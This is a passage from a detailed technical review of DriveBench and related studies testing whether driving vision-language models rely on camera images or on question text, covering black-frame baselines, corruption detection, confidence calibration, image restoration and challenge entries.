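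### How a position becomes a direction

Xie and colleagues illustrate this guessing with an object at pixel position (480, 520). With no image, the model infers that the object is near the centre of the picture, is probably a vehicle on the road, and is therefore most likely going ahead. The guess is sensible, and the sample answer openly bases it on the coordinates.

Xie and colleagues also map the answers, with a panel for each camera and a point at each object's position, coloured by the option the model chose. They use the map of Qwen2-VL 7B's black-frame answers to argue that the model can guess from the camera and position. The argument is sound in principle because the frames are all the same, so only the text can make the answers differ systematically. But a map doesn't measure how closely the answers follow the position. One could measure this by training a simple program to predict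 the model's answer from the camera and coordinates alone, then testing it on questions left out of the training.

A map of answers to clean frames would be harder to interpret, because real vehicles also turn more often in some parts of the view than in others. Even a model that judged every vehicle from the image would produce clusters. To tell whether a model relies on the image or on a vehicle's position, one has to look at vehicles whose direction is unusual for their position.

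GPT-4o made several mistakes of this kind with clean frames. In one example from Xie and colleagues, a vehicle about a fifth of the way across the front view was turning right, but GPT-4o said it was turning left. In another, a vehicle about 70% of the way across the rear view was turning left, but GPT-4o said it was turning right. GPT-4o cited the car's orientation and the road markings to support the second answer, as if it had judged the direction from the image. Xie and colleagues attribute both mistakes to the vehicle's position in the frame. They chose these examples to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how common the mistake is, but they suggest that position can influence an answer even when a clear image contradicts that answer.

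### Adding two earlier frames

Qwen2-VL 7B might have relied on the text because a single frame shows too little about motion. Xie and colleagues tested this by adding the two previous nuScenes keyframes, recorded about half a second and one second earlier. In the text-only version, they made all the frames black.

| Frames | Clean | Black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One moment | 59.0% | 56.5% | 2.5 points |
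| With the two previous keyframes | 61.0% | 51.5% | 9.5 points |

Xie and colleagues conclude that earlier frames can help but do not solve the problem, because the model still scores 51.5% without any visual information. But that score is only three questions above the constant-answer baseline. The gap between clean and black frames grew from five questions to 19, which is hard to attribute to chance unless nearly half of the 200 answers changed between right and wrong. The model appears to have depended much more on the images when they could show movement.

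However, most of the wider gap comes from the black-frame score, which fell by ten questions, while the clean score rose by only four. The question still included the coordinates, but the model made less use of them. Seeing several black frames in a row may have made it more likely to give its default answer or no valid answer. The text-only score therefore depends on how many black frames a model receives, so 56.5% isn't a fixed measure of what the model can get from the text.

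### What a model learns from lopsided answers

DriveLM-Agent shows what can happen when a model trains on questions that nearly always have the same answer. Xie and colleagues tested it on the original DriveLM mix with normal images, with all pixels set to zero, and with all visual features set to zero:

| Input | Perception accuracy | Behaviour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 95.6% | 58.8% |
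| Zero pixels | 64.9% | 28.2% |
| Zero visual features | 90.7% | 35.9% |
| Random guessing | 27.6% | 23.4% |

Neither blank input contains any information about the road, but the perception accuracies differ by 26 points. The difference must come from how the model responds to each kind of blank. Xie and colleagues don't explain it, but a simplified picture of the model suggests a likely reason. Suppose the model gives each option *a* a score

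$$s_a = b_a + t_a + v_a$$

and chooses the option with the highest total. Here *b* is a standing preference learned from the training answers, *t* comes from the wording of the question, and *v* comes from the visual features. Setting the features to zero removes *v*, which leaves the preference for "Going ahead" and whatever the wording adds. That would give an accuracy near 90%, about what Xie and colleagues say that "Going ahead" can score on such questions.

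A black picture still produces features, so *v* isn't zero. The picture is always the same, so *v* is the same for every question, and it may happen to favour a turn. If it does, the model chooses a turn whenever *v* outweighs its usual preference, and that choice is usually wrong. A real VLM doesn't simply add three numbers, but the example shows how a black frame can lower a score without removing any information that the zero-feature score depended on. The same effect could explain part of the large drops that Qwen2-VL 72B and five other models had on DriveBench.

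Training on skewed answers encourages a strong standing preference. Suppose 90% of the training answers are "Going ahead" and 5% are each kind of turn. A model that spreads its bets evenly over three options has an average training loss of ln 3, or 1.10. One that has learned only the frequencies has a loss of

$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.05 \approx 0.39$$

The model has reduced its loss by 64% without using an image. After that, only the minority of examples with turning vehicles strongly train it to recognize a turn.

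The preference for "Going ahead" also makes sense on the data it came from, where that answer is 18 times as likely as "Turn left" before the model looks at the picture. "Turn left" becomes the better guess only when the evidence in the picture favours it by more than 18 to 1. On DriveBench's rebalanced questions, the ratio between the two answers is only about 2 to 1, so the old preference is much too strong.

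Xie and colleagues argue that DriveLM-Agent has memorised the majority choices, and the 90.7% fits that explanation. But the clean image still lowered the share of wrong perception answers from 9.3% to 4.4% and raised behaviour accuracy by 23 points over zero features. When one answer dominates, a high score without images can make the benefit of having them easy to miss.

Memorising the majority answer can't explain DriveLM-Agent's results on DriveBench either. A model that always answered "Going ahead" would score 50% there, but DriveLM-Agent scored 40% with clean frames and 23% with black ones. Its accuracy on the original questions implies that it got about 95% of the "Going ahead" questions right, if those made up 90% of the total. The same success rate would have given it at least 47% on DriveBench even if it got every turn wrong, so something besides the mix of answers must have changed.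 The cause may be DriveBench's longer prompt, which asks for an explanation and barely resembles the short template answers that the model trained on.

### Advice that fits almost any road

Some answers to open-ended planning questions are nearly always reasonable. Xie and colleagues give "maintain a safe distance" and "be cautious" as examples of answers models give when they rely on common sense. Most of the vehicles around a car at any moment require no reaction from its driver, so a reference answer such as keeping the same speed is the free-text equivalent of a majority answer, although nobody has counted how often it is correct.

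Questions about what could cause a collision may be even easier to answer without the image. Xie and colleagues show GPT-4o's answer to one such question under simulated motion blur. GPT-4o said that suddenly speeding up or changing lanes could lead to a collision, and recommended keeping a steady speed and signalling clearly. The judge gave the answer 87 out of 100. The answer identified the object as a vehicle in the centre of the image, but the rest would apply to almost any nearby vehicle. In two other scenes, GPT-4o's main recommendations differed, but both lists included using turn signals when planning a manoeuvre.

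With black frames, GPT-4o keeps 97% of its clean planning score and 96% of its clean prediction score. Such small drops would be expected if it gave much the same general advice each time, especially with a judge that is lenient towards plausible inventions, but averages can't show that the answers were the same. Qwen2-VL 7B could also have given safe general advice, but it seems to have done so less than GPT-4o. Its planning score drops from 57.0 to 41.7 without images, even though its perception accuracy hardly changes.

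DriveBench has no constant-answer baseline for planning. An experimenter could submit one fixed piece of advice for each type of planning question and have the same judge grade it against all 600 references. If that advice scored around 70, it would be enough to explain GPT-4o's score of 73 without images. DriveLM-Agent may already be close to such a test, since it learned the template of the reference answers. It scores 68.7 on planning with clean frames and 65.2 with black ones, both higher than any open general-purpose model's score with clean frames.

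Some planning answers also depend on information that no camera shows. For example, turning left at an empty intersection may be correct only because the driver's route went that way. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a report on a VLM for driving, similarly states that many reference answers in existing driving question sets cannot be inferred from the visual input alone. Like the hard cases that Xie and colleagues excluded from DriveBench, such questions narrow the gap between scores on clean and black images, even for a model that uses its images.

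### Do equal scores mean that the image made no difference?

Xie and colleagues conclude that VLMs rely mainly on common sense or text when the image is degraded. This has to be true for black frames, because the model has nothing else to rely on. They are more cautious about clean frames, writing that the nearly equal accuracies suggest the answers "might mainly be based on general knowledge". That is well supported for LLaVA-1.5's perception answers, which never varied, but it doesn't follow from GPT-4o's scores.

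GPT-4o answered 118 perception questions correctly with clean frames and 119 with black ones. Let *x* be the number it got right both times. The questions it got right at least once number 118 + 119 − *x*, and this can't be more than 200, so *x* is at least 37. It also can't be more than 118. Everything in between is compatible with the published totals:

| Right both times | Right only with clean frame | Right only with black frame | Wrong both times |
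|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 0 | 1 | 81 |
| 70 | 48 | 49 | 33 |
| 37 | 81 | 82 | 0 |

The image changed the result of one question in the top row and 163 in the bottom row. The accuracies are 59% and 59.5% in every row.

The results for Camera Crash make the top row unlikely. Under Camera Crash, the single view for each perception question is either intact or black. If GPT-4o answers the same input the same way each time, every question it gets right with both clean and black frames must also be right under Camera Crash. It got only 100 right there, so *x* can be at most 100. On that assumption, at least 18 questions were right only with the clean frame and at least 19 only with the black one, so the image changed the result of at least 37 questions. The low sampling temperature makes GPT-4o's answers fairly but not perfectly repeatable, so some of the 37 could be variation between runs. Repeating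 the clean run would show how many.

If the image did change that many results, GPT-4o was not ignoring it. But the image introduced about as many errors as it corrected, which is hardly better for a driving assistant than ignoring the image. GPT-4o was no more accurate on these questions with the image than without it, so that part of Xie and colleagues' criticism still stands.

A model that gives the same answer with and without a usable image may still have used the image when it was available. For example, a person who sees a car following straight behind will say that it is going ahead, and may guess the same from the words "rear camera" alone. A better test would keep the question fixed and change what the image shows. Researchers could search nuScenes for pairs of vehicles at almost the same position in the same camera's view, one turning and one going ahead. A model that relied on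 the coordinates would give the same answer for both and get exactly one right. Goyal and colleagues took this approach with ordinary photographs, and it would not require corrupted images.

Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) compare results question by question in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. Their benchmark, DriveAnswer, asks each question twice, once with all the nuScenes frames needed to answer it and once with some of that evidence withheld. A model should answer the first time and abstain the second. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer relative of the Qwen2-VL models, answered 54.8% of the questions correctly with enough evidence and abstained on 49.3% without it. Given those averages, the share of questions it handled correctly both times could have been anywhere from 4% to 49%, and the measured share was 17.4%.

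On questions about motion, the same model was right 83.2% of the time when it had enough evidence but handled only 1.1% of the pairs correctly, because it almost never abstained when the evidence was missing. Across all the main question types, the five models that Nguyen and colleagues tested answered between 30% and 71% of the questions for which they lacked evidence. Answering these questions differs from answering from a black frame, because the vehicle often remains visible and only the earlier frames or another view are missing. A model that answers too readily may therefore still be using the picture it has.

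Training on both versions of each question raised Qwen3-VL-8B's share of correctly handled pairs from 17.4% to 82.9%. Unlike in DriveLM, a model can't learn when to answer from the frequency of "Going ahead", because every question appears once with an answer and once with an instruction to abstain. However, the share of objects the model located correctly fell slightly, from 62.1% to 59.7%, and rose to 83.1% only when Nguyen and colleagues also trained it to locate them.

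There is also evidence that damaged images influence models even when their accuracy stays level. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models with glare, fog, motion blur and partly blocked lenses. They also calculated an uncertainty score that combines how unsure a model is with how much the important parts of the image contributed to its answer. They measured how well this score separated correct answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For DriveFusionQA-4B, a model trained for driving questions, accuracy on a set of nuScenes questions rose slightly, from 35.3% with clean images to between 36.3% and 37.7% with damaged ones, but the uncertainty score became worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones, falling from 61.6 to between 54.9 and 59.7 on that scale.

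The questions were the same, so the corruption had changed the model's responses in a way that accuracy didn't measure. Mammen and colleagues conclude that models can still make some use of corrupted images, and they contrast this with DriveBench's emphasis on plausible answers from degraded input. Their evidence is indirect, because a model's uncertainty can separate easy questions from hard ones without the image. A value above 50 therefore doesn't prove that the image contributed. Running the same measure on black frames would show how much of the separation comes from the text, but none of their four corruptions removes the image completely.

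## Do the models notice a ruined frame, and can that be put to use?

A model that detected a ruined frame could decline to answer or use software to repair the image. Xie and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the DriveBench models detect corrupted frames. In the first, they mentioned the corruption in the question and measured how accuracy changed. In the second, they asked the models to name the corruption in an image.

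### Mentioning the corruption in the question

GPT-4 rewrote the questions to mention the corruption, as in "what are the important objects in the snowy day". The models answered the original and rewritten questions using frames with the same kind of corruption. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the multiple-choice perception questions.

| Model | Average change over 15 corruptions | Lowest | Highest |
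|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | −19.6 | −37.0 (Water Splash) | +5.9 (Color Quantization) |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | −10.3 | −29.9 (Frame Lost) | −3.0 (Zoom Blur) |
| Phi-3.5 | −9.3 | −16.4 (Camera Crash) | −6.9 (Bit Error) |
| GPT-4o | −8.0 | −14.3 (H.265 Compression) | +0.6 (Zoom Blur) |
| InternVL2 | −7.1 | −17.5 (Camera Crash) | −0.2 (Frame Lost) |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | −6.1 | −13.1 (H.265 Compression) | +11.0 (Frame Lost) |
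| Phi-3 | −4.5 | −33.2 (Water Splash) | +17.9 (Bit Error) |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | −0.4 | −9.0 (Frame Lost) | +2.6 (Water Splash) |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | +0.6 | −2.1 (H.265 Compression) | +2.6 (Water Splash) |

Some responses also expressed more doubt, which Xie and colleagues take as a sign that some models detect when their visual input is unreliable. If so, GPT-4o detected it only occasionally. Its accuracy fell eight points from about 57%. If this was only because it declined to answer some questions, and it declined those it would have got right at the same rate as those it would have got wrong, then it declined roughly one question in seven.

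The trouble with this experiment is that the question gives the answer away. A model that ignored the image completely could read that a camera had failed and decline to answer. To separate the effect of the wording from the effect of seeing the damage, an experimenter would also have to mention the corruption while showing the clean frame. The part of the change that depends on the image would be

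$$\Delta = (A_{\text{corrupted, mentioned}} - A_{\text{corrupted, plain}}) - (A_{\text{clean, mentioned}} - A_{\text{clean, plain}})$$

where *A* is accuracy. If mentioning fog cost nine points with a foggy frame and eight with a clean one, only one point would depend on seeing the fog. Xie and colleagues describe no such control with clean frames.

The results contain some indirect evidence that much of the models' caution came from the wording of the prompt. If the caution depended on the image, it should increase when the corruption hides more. In the human check, people got 12 of 15 perception questions right with Brightness and only 5 of 15 with Fog. Mentioning the corruption lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.7 points with Brightness and 9.0 with Fog. Qwen2-VL 7B lost 9.7 and 9.5 points, and Phi-3.5 lost 9.8 and 9.0. Across all the corruptions, GPT-4o lost an average of 7.5 points on the seven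 that people handled best and 8.5 on the other eight. The human sample is small, so this comparison is rough, but the models' caution seems to have little to do with how much of the scene was visible.

When the prompt mentioned lost frames, accuracy fell from 56% to 26% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL but rose from 29.5% to 40.5% for the 72-billion version. The smaller model had been guessing well from the coordinates, and the new wording may have stopped it from guessing. Declining to answer can't raise accuracy, so the wording must also affect the answers in some other way.

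The set of rewritten questions also doesn't quite match the original. Xie and colleagues say that GPT-4 changed the correct answers where necessary, and there are 5,475 rewritten perception questions, where 15 full copies would make 6,000. The effect can be checked with the LLaVA-1.5 models, which answer "Going ahead" nearly every time, so their accuracy is essentially the share of questions with that answer. Both model sizes gained exactly 0.25 points with Snow and 2.60 with Water Splash, which would fit 100 correct answers out of 199 and 101 out of 192. Some questions therefore seem to be missing, but the mix of correct answers barely changed, so this can't explain drops of eight or ten points.

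### Asking which corruption an image has

The second experiment is better evidence, because the question doesn't name the corruption and the model has to choose it from a list. These are the percentages of correct choices for six models, followed by the average for all 12.

| Model | Weather and light | External disturbance | Sensor failure | Motion blur | Transmission error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
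| Oryx | 53.2 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 72.5 | 39.7 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 59.8 | 45.5 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 44.8 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 76.7 | 37.5 | 22.8 | 57.0 | 35.8 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4o | 57.2 | 29.3 | 44.3 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 40.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.6 | 15.5 | 24.1 | 79.8 | 15.5 | 39.3 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.0 | 22.3 | 17.5 | 18.2 |
| All 12 models | 57.0 | 30.8 | 27.1 | 50.3 | 27.6 | 38.5 |

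The models did best on weather, which often appears in photographs and captions on the internet. They did worst on sensor failures, although that group includes black images, which should be the easiest damage to notice. The labels may be part of the reason, because Camera Crash and Frame Lost look the same at a single moment, so a model can notice that an image is black and still pick the wrong name. For those two corruptions, Xie and colleagues also asked how many cameras had failed, and a model could notice that something was missing but get the count wrong.

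LLaVA-1.5 13B chose the right name for 80% of the motion blurs, yet it answered "Going ahead" to the perception questions whatever the frame showed. Xie and colleagues conclude that it recognises the damage but answers from general knowledge anyway. That is plausible, but the model could instead tend to choose certain names. If it defaulted to "motion blur", it would score well on motion blur and badly on most other groups, and it did score only 15.5% each on external disturbances and transmission errors. Counting how often it chose each name would show which explanation is right.

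As in the first experiment, there is no result for clean frames. The question "what is the current corruption" assumes that the frame is damaged, but a car must first detect whether it is. False alarms matter especially when damage is rare. If 1% of frames were damaged, and a model flagged 90% of those but also 10% of the clean ones, only about 8% of its warnings would be correct.

### Does confidence fall when the image gets worse?

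A model could also become less confident in its answers when an image is damaged, even if it doesn't mention the damage. Mammen and colleagues measured confidence in their tests with damaged images. They tested three general models and two that had further training for driving, DriveFusionQA-4B and Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5-10B. All five have 10 billion parameters or fewer. They report the strength of each corruption, which DriveBench does not. Their fog, for example, has an opacity between 40% and 80%, and their glare is a white spot at a random place in the picture.

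Two of their measures compare the probability a model gives its answer with whether the answer is right. For the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in group *b*, and *n* is the total. A model that is 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an ECE of 30 points. The Brier score works answer by answer:

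$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

where *c* is the confidence, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

The third measure, AUROC, fell for DriveFusionQA-4B while the model's accuracy rose slightly. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The uncertainty scores come from an existing method, VAUQ, which estimates how much the image contributed to an answer by masking the parts the model attended to most.

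A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A model that is always 50% confident and right half the time has a perfect ECE of zero, but its confidence is no help in telling its right answers from its wrong ones. DriveFusionQA-4B came close to this on DrivingVQA, a set of questions from French driving theory tests. With clean images, it had the lowest ECE of the five models (13.5), but its AUROC was 49.0.

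Glare did the most damage on the 1,117 nuScenes questions in the study. The table gives each percentage for clean images first, then for glare. The average confidence is calculated from the other figures. It is at most accuracy plus ECE, and equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every confidence group.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence, at most | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
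| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 49.5 → 63.4 | 92 → 93 | 67.0 → 60.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 54.7 → 63.3 | 93 → 93 | 63.5 → 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 → 37.2 | 29.5 → 40.4 | 74 → 78 | 64.7 → 52.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 → 45.1 | 19.1 → 21.9 | 69 → 67 | 51.7 → 55.2 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 23.8 → 22.0 | 59 → 58 | 61.6 → 54.9 |

Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell by nearly 13 points in glare, but its confidence apparently stayed the same. The reported Brier score of 60 supports this estimate, since a model that was always 93% confident and right 29.5% of the time would score about 61. Gemma4-E4B behaved in much the same way. Any software that relied on these models' confidence to detect a bad image would have missed the glare.

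Alpamayo's confidence followed its accuracy more closely. With blurred patches on the lens, its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 43.6%, and its average confidence seems to have fallen from about 69% to 64%. Its AUROC rose from 51.7 to 60.5, so its uncertainty predicted its mistakes better.

On the French theory questions, no corruption changed any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. This is limited evidence of robustness, since many of the questions also test knowledge of driving rules. The uncertainty score's AUROC on these questions was between 48.7 and 57.3 for every model in every condition, so the score was a poor guide to mistakes even with clean images.

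### Giving more weight to the relevant part of the image

Mammen and colleagues also tried to improve the answers with Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA), a method that another team had developed for VLMs in general. VEA requires no training. It uses attention, the weights a model gives to different parts of its input, to find the relevant regions of the image and emphasise them. For Qwen3.5-9B, it uses the attention from only one of the model's 32 layers, and the researchers chose that layer by profiling.

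The results vary a lot by model and by type of question. With VEA, Qwen3.5-9B recovered 5.4 of the 12.6 points it had lost to glare on the nuScenes questions, and its accuracy with clean images hardly changed. But LLaVA-OneVision-7B got worse on the same questions in every condition, by 1.2 to 4.0 points.

Alpamayo gained most consistently, by 6.7 to 7.8 points on the French questions. It also gained 7.4 points there with clean images, so VEA was improving its answers generally. The comparison may also be unfair. Mammen and colleagues list a limit of 128 tokens per answer for their ordinary run on these questions and 512 for the run with VEA, which would give a model more room to reason. The higher limit can't fully explain the gains, because Alpamayo also gained 3.2 to 8.5 points on the nuScenes questions, for which they list no such difference.

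VEA made Alpamayo more accurate on the French questions but worsened all three measures of its confidence. It also lowered Alpamayo's accuracy by 1.3 to 4.1 points on STRIDE-QA, which asks about distances and directions in consecutive frames. Mammen and colleagues point out that emphasising part of an image adds no information about motion.

Finding the relevant regions usually added less than a second per question, but about three seconds for DriveFusionQA-4B on STRIDE-QA. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres each second, so this delay would matter on the road.

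### Repairing the image before using it

In the ICCV version of the DriveBench paper, Xie and colleagues use corruption awareness in a method called Robust Agentic Utilization (RAU). A VLM, InternVL2, identifies the corruption in a camera image and selects a restoration model for it. The restored image then goes to a conventional 3D object detector. The detector needs no retraining, and engineers can cover a new corruption by adding another restoration model. Since weather and light rarely change from one frame to the next, the VLM would need to run only when conditions change.

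Xie and colleagues trained six copies of a restoration network called AirNet, one per corruption, on 600 nuScenes images and their corrupted versions. They tested the method on RoboBEV's corrupted images with two detectors, BEVFormer and DETR3D. They measured performance with the nuScenes detection score, which depends half on how well the detector finds objects and half on how accurately it estimates their position, size, direction, speed and attributes. On clean images, BEVFormer scores 51.7 and DETR3D scores 43.4.

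| Corruption | InternVL2 names it correctly | BEVFormer, without → with RAU | DETR3D, without → with RAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 66.3% | 16.9 → 41.3 | 17.2 → 39.4 |
| Motion Blur | 17.4% | 22.9 → 28.4 | 22.2 → 26.7 |
| Dark | 75.2% | 25.3 → 29.2 | 28.9 → 29.7 |
| Brightness | 51.7% | 41.7 → 42.8 | 41.8 → 41.1 |
| Fog | 100.0% | 40.6 → 41.3 | 40.5 → 39.0 |
| Color Quantization | 99.7% | 36.4 → 29.7 | 34.0 → 28.8 |
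| Average | 68.4% | 30.6 → 35.4 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

BEVFormer's average rises by 15.7% and DETR3D's by 10.9%. The paper's text reverses these gains, giving 10.9% for BEVFormer and 15.6% for DETR3D. Either way, the method recovers only about a quarter of the performance lost to the corruptions.

Nearly all of the gain comes from snow. With snow excluded, BEVFormer's average improvement would be 0.9 points, and DETR3D would do 0.4 points worse with the repairs than without them. Removing snow from an image is still useful, but the averages overstate how broadly RAU helps.

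Recognising the corruption correctly did not always improve detection. InternVL2 identified reduced colours almost perfectly, but restoring the images lowered both detectors' scores by five points or more. Xie and colleagues explain that the colour information is mostly gone and AirNet can't restore it. The system would have done better to leave those images alone. With motion blur, InternVL2 was right only 17% of the time, but both detectors improved. Either the few correct choices helped a lot or a restoration model meant for another corruption helped too.

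It is hard to tell how much the VLM contributed, because the experiment only compares the complete method with no repair at all. A small image classifier might choose the restoration model just as well, and a single model trained on all six corruptions might make that choice unnecessary. There are also no results for clean images, which the VLM could send for unnecessary repair if it mistakes them for corrupted ones.

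Xie and colleagues did not try RAU on driving questions, but they suggest that future work could restore images before giving them to a VLM. Restoration wouldn't change LLaVA-1.5's constant perception answers, and it couldn't recover a black frame.

### A competition with corrupted frames

Two entries in the 2025 RoboSense Challenge had scores that didn't fall when the frames were corrupted, though this may not mean they solved the problem. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2026), who organised the competition for the robotics conference IROS, describe it in *The RoboSense Challenge*. One of its five tracks used driving questions in the style of DriveBench, with clean images in the first phase and corrupted ones in the second. The second phase also added questions about the type of corruption and counted for 80% of the final score.

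*Enhancing Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving through Task-Specific Prompting and Spatial Reasoning* (Wu and Luo, 2025) describes the second-placed entry, and *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (Yu, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes the fourth-placed one. Both teams used versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL without training them further, and both report higher overall scores than the organisers do.

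| Entry | Team's report: clean → corrupted | Organisers' report: clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Luo | 70.9 → 72.9 | 66.1 → 56.8 |
| Yu and colleagues | 66.9 → 67.4 | 59.4 → 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the organisers' baseline | | 42.5 → 43.7 |

Both entries score lower in the corrupted phase, according to the organisers' figures. The two phases had different questions, so the corruption may not be the only cause. The teams' figures differ from the organisers' mostly on multiple-choice questions. Wu and Luo report 95.5% on the prediction questions in the corrupted phase, while the organisers give them 51.5%. For Yu and colleagues, the figures are 85.4% and 49.6%. The reason is unclear, but the teams may have reported later submissions, or the answer format may have affected the scores. Yu and colleagues noticed that the scoring program marked a bare "A" as wrong but accepted "A" followed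 by the text of the option.

The prediction scores of about 50% are probably worse than a constant answer would achieve. Yu and colleagues tried the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with several prompts, and its accuracy on these questions stayed at exactly 59.2% in the clean phase and 61.56% in the corrupted phase. The other scores changed with the prompt, so the model was most likely giving the same answer to every prediction question. If so, that answer is correct for about 60% of them.

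### Did the improvement come from the images?

Wu and Luo sorted the questions into seven types and wrote a separate prompt for each. The prompts describe the camera layout and include rules, such as one stating that anything in a rear camera is behind the car. That rule addresses the mistake Qwen2-VL 72B made about the car in the rear camera. The team also gave the model more images, including an enlarged crop of the object in question and frames from two earlier moments.

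Some of this visual help appears to have worked. In the clean phase, adding the crops and the explanation of coordinates raised the overall score from 53.8 to 60.8. Wu and Luo introduced both at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the crops. In the corrupted phase, matching the earlier frames to the type of question added only 1.4 points.

The largest gain in the corrupted phase came from rewording the prompt. Wu and Luo told the model to consider each possible outcome before deciding, such as an object entering or not entering the car's path. Their accuracy on prediction questions rose from 67.8% to 95.5%, which accounts for most of the 13.9 points they gained overall. The new prompt may have helped the model use the frames better, but it added no visual information, and the organisers' score of 51.5% doesn't confirm the improvement.

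In the corrupted phase, Yu and colleagues also gave the model information from nuScenes' annotations. For each object near the ego vehicle, the prompt listed the camera, position, category, distance and often whether the object was moving. An entry might describe a moving car 28 metres behind the ego vehicle. The team also drew boxes around the objects and stated the ego vehicle's speed and heading. In the instructions, they called this list the only valid set of objects in the scene.

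A steady score under these conditions is weak evidence that the model can see through fog, because the annotators worked from the original recordings and the list stayed accurate however badly the software damaged the frames. A car in real fog has no such list unless its other sensors can supply one. Yu and colleagues write that their system "maintains 96% accuracy under severe visual corruption", but the only score in their final results that fits this claim is 96.9% on the multiple-choice perception questions. The organisers' figure for those questions is 58.2%.

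However, the annotations alone added little to the overall score. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 56.9 with only the ego vehicle's speed and heading in the prompt. Adding the object list and boxes raised this to 58.2, and writing separate prompts for the different tasks raised it to 67.4. Part of the gain from separate prompts may come from the annotations, because every test of those prompts included the object list. Neither team reports a run with black frames, which would have shown directly how much of the score came from text.

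Both teams report perfect scores for naming the corruption. In Wu and Luo's system, Qwen2.5-VL 72B was right 97% of the time, and 100% when it also had a clean image for comparison. These scores are far above the DriveBench models' 18% to 52%, though the questions differed. But neither system used this ability to answer other kinds of questions. Each chose its prompt by the type of question, so a model could identify thick fog in one answer and describe a distant car in the next as if the air were clear.

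The winning entry, from the team TQL, also named every corruption correctly. In the official results of Kong and colleagues, it answered 92% of multiple-choice perception questions correctly in the clean phase and 53% in the corrupted phase. A team outside the top five named only 80% of the corruptions but answered 99% of the perception questions in the corrupted phase correctly.

The scoring gave the teams little reason to have their models express doubt. Yu and colleagues observed that the judge gave longer answers higher marks, and their prompt asks for long, detailed answers. It also instructs the model to avoid the words "maybe", "likely" and "seems", which makes it hard for the model to indicate that it can't make out an object.

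## Does the pattern hold for other questions, newer models and planned trajectories?

Nearly all of DriveBench's evidence comes from DriveLM's questions. Xie and colleagues also had four models predict driving actions on a second dataset to see whether the findings hold elsewhere. Other researchers have since removed or damaged the images in tests with newer models, different questions and planned trajectories.

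### Choosing an action

Xie and colleagues call the second dataset nuScenes-OIA in their text but BDD-OIA in their table. Which one they used matters a little because DriveBench's frames come from nuScenes, and a dataset from the same recordings would be a less independent check.

They chose one corruption from each of their five groups and measured performance with the F1 score. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of a model's predicted actions that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of correct actions that the model predicts:

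$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

These are the scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Clean | Black | Snow | Color Quantization | Motion Blur | Saturate | Lens Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 27.0 | 17.6 | 27.9 | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 27.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 15.6 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 15.8 | 15.6 | 15.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 20.7 | 15.4 | 16.2 | 20.8 | 28.2 | 21.0 | 19.5 |
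| Phi-3.5 | 29.1 | 15.4 | 15.7 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 20.7 | 25.3 |

With black frames, three of the models score exactly 15.44. They probably all repeated the same answer every time, since different models are unlikely to make the same mix of right and wrong choices. For example, if the score is an average of separate F1 scores for four actions, a model would get 15.44 by always predicting an action that is correct in about 45% of scenes.

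LLaVA-1.6 scores 15.57 with clean frames, so it apparently gave that answer almost every time with images too. Like LLaVA-1.5's constant 50% on DriveBench's perception questions, its steady score is not a sign of robustness.

For the other three models, one can calculate the share of the image's benefit that survives a corruption:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{S_{\text{corrupted}} - S_{\text{black}}}{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{black}}}$$

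where *S* is the score in each condition. Phi-3.5 keeps 90% of the benefit with motion blur and 72% with an obstacle on the lens, but only 14% with fewer colours and 2% in snow. Qwen2-VL 7B keeps 14% in snow, while motion blur raises its score 7.5 points above the clean one. LLaVA-1.5 keeps at least 88% under every corruption.

Xie and colleagues conclude that performance with corrupted frames "remains close to that under clean inputs". This is true of LLaVA-1.5 and, for an uninteresting reason, of LLaVA-1.6. For the other two models, six of the ten corrupted scores differ from the clean score by more than two points, five of them lower. The check therefore only weakly supports the claim that corruption generally makes little difference.

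It gives even less support for extending the black-frame result. On DriveBench's perception questions, Qwen2-VL 7B and Phi-3.5 kept their accuracy without images, and LLaVA-1.5 7B gave the same answer regardless of the image. Here, all three lost 5 to 14 points when the frames were black. Evidently, how much a model relies on the image can depend on the kind of question.

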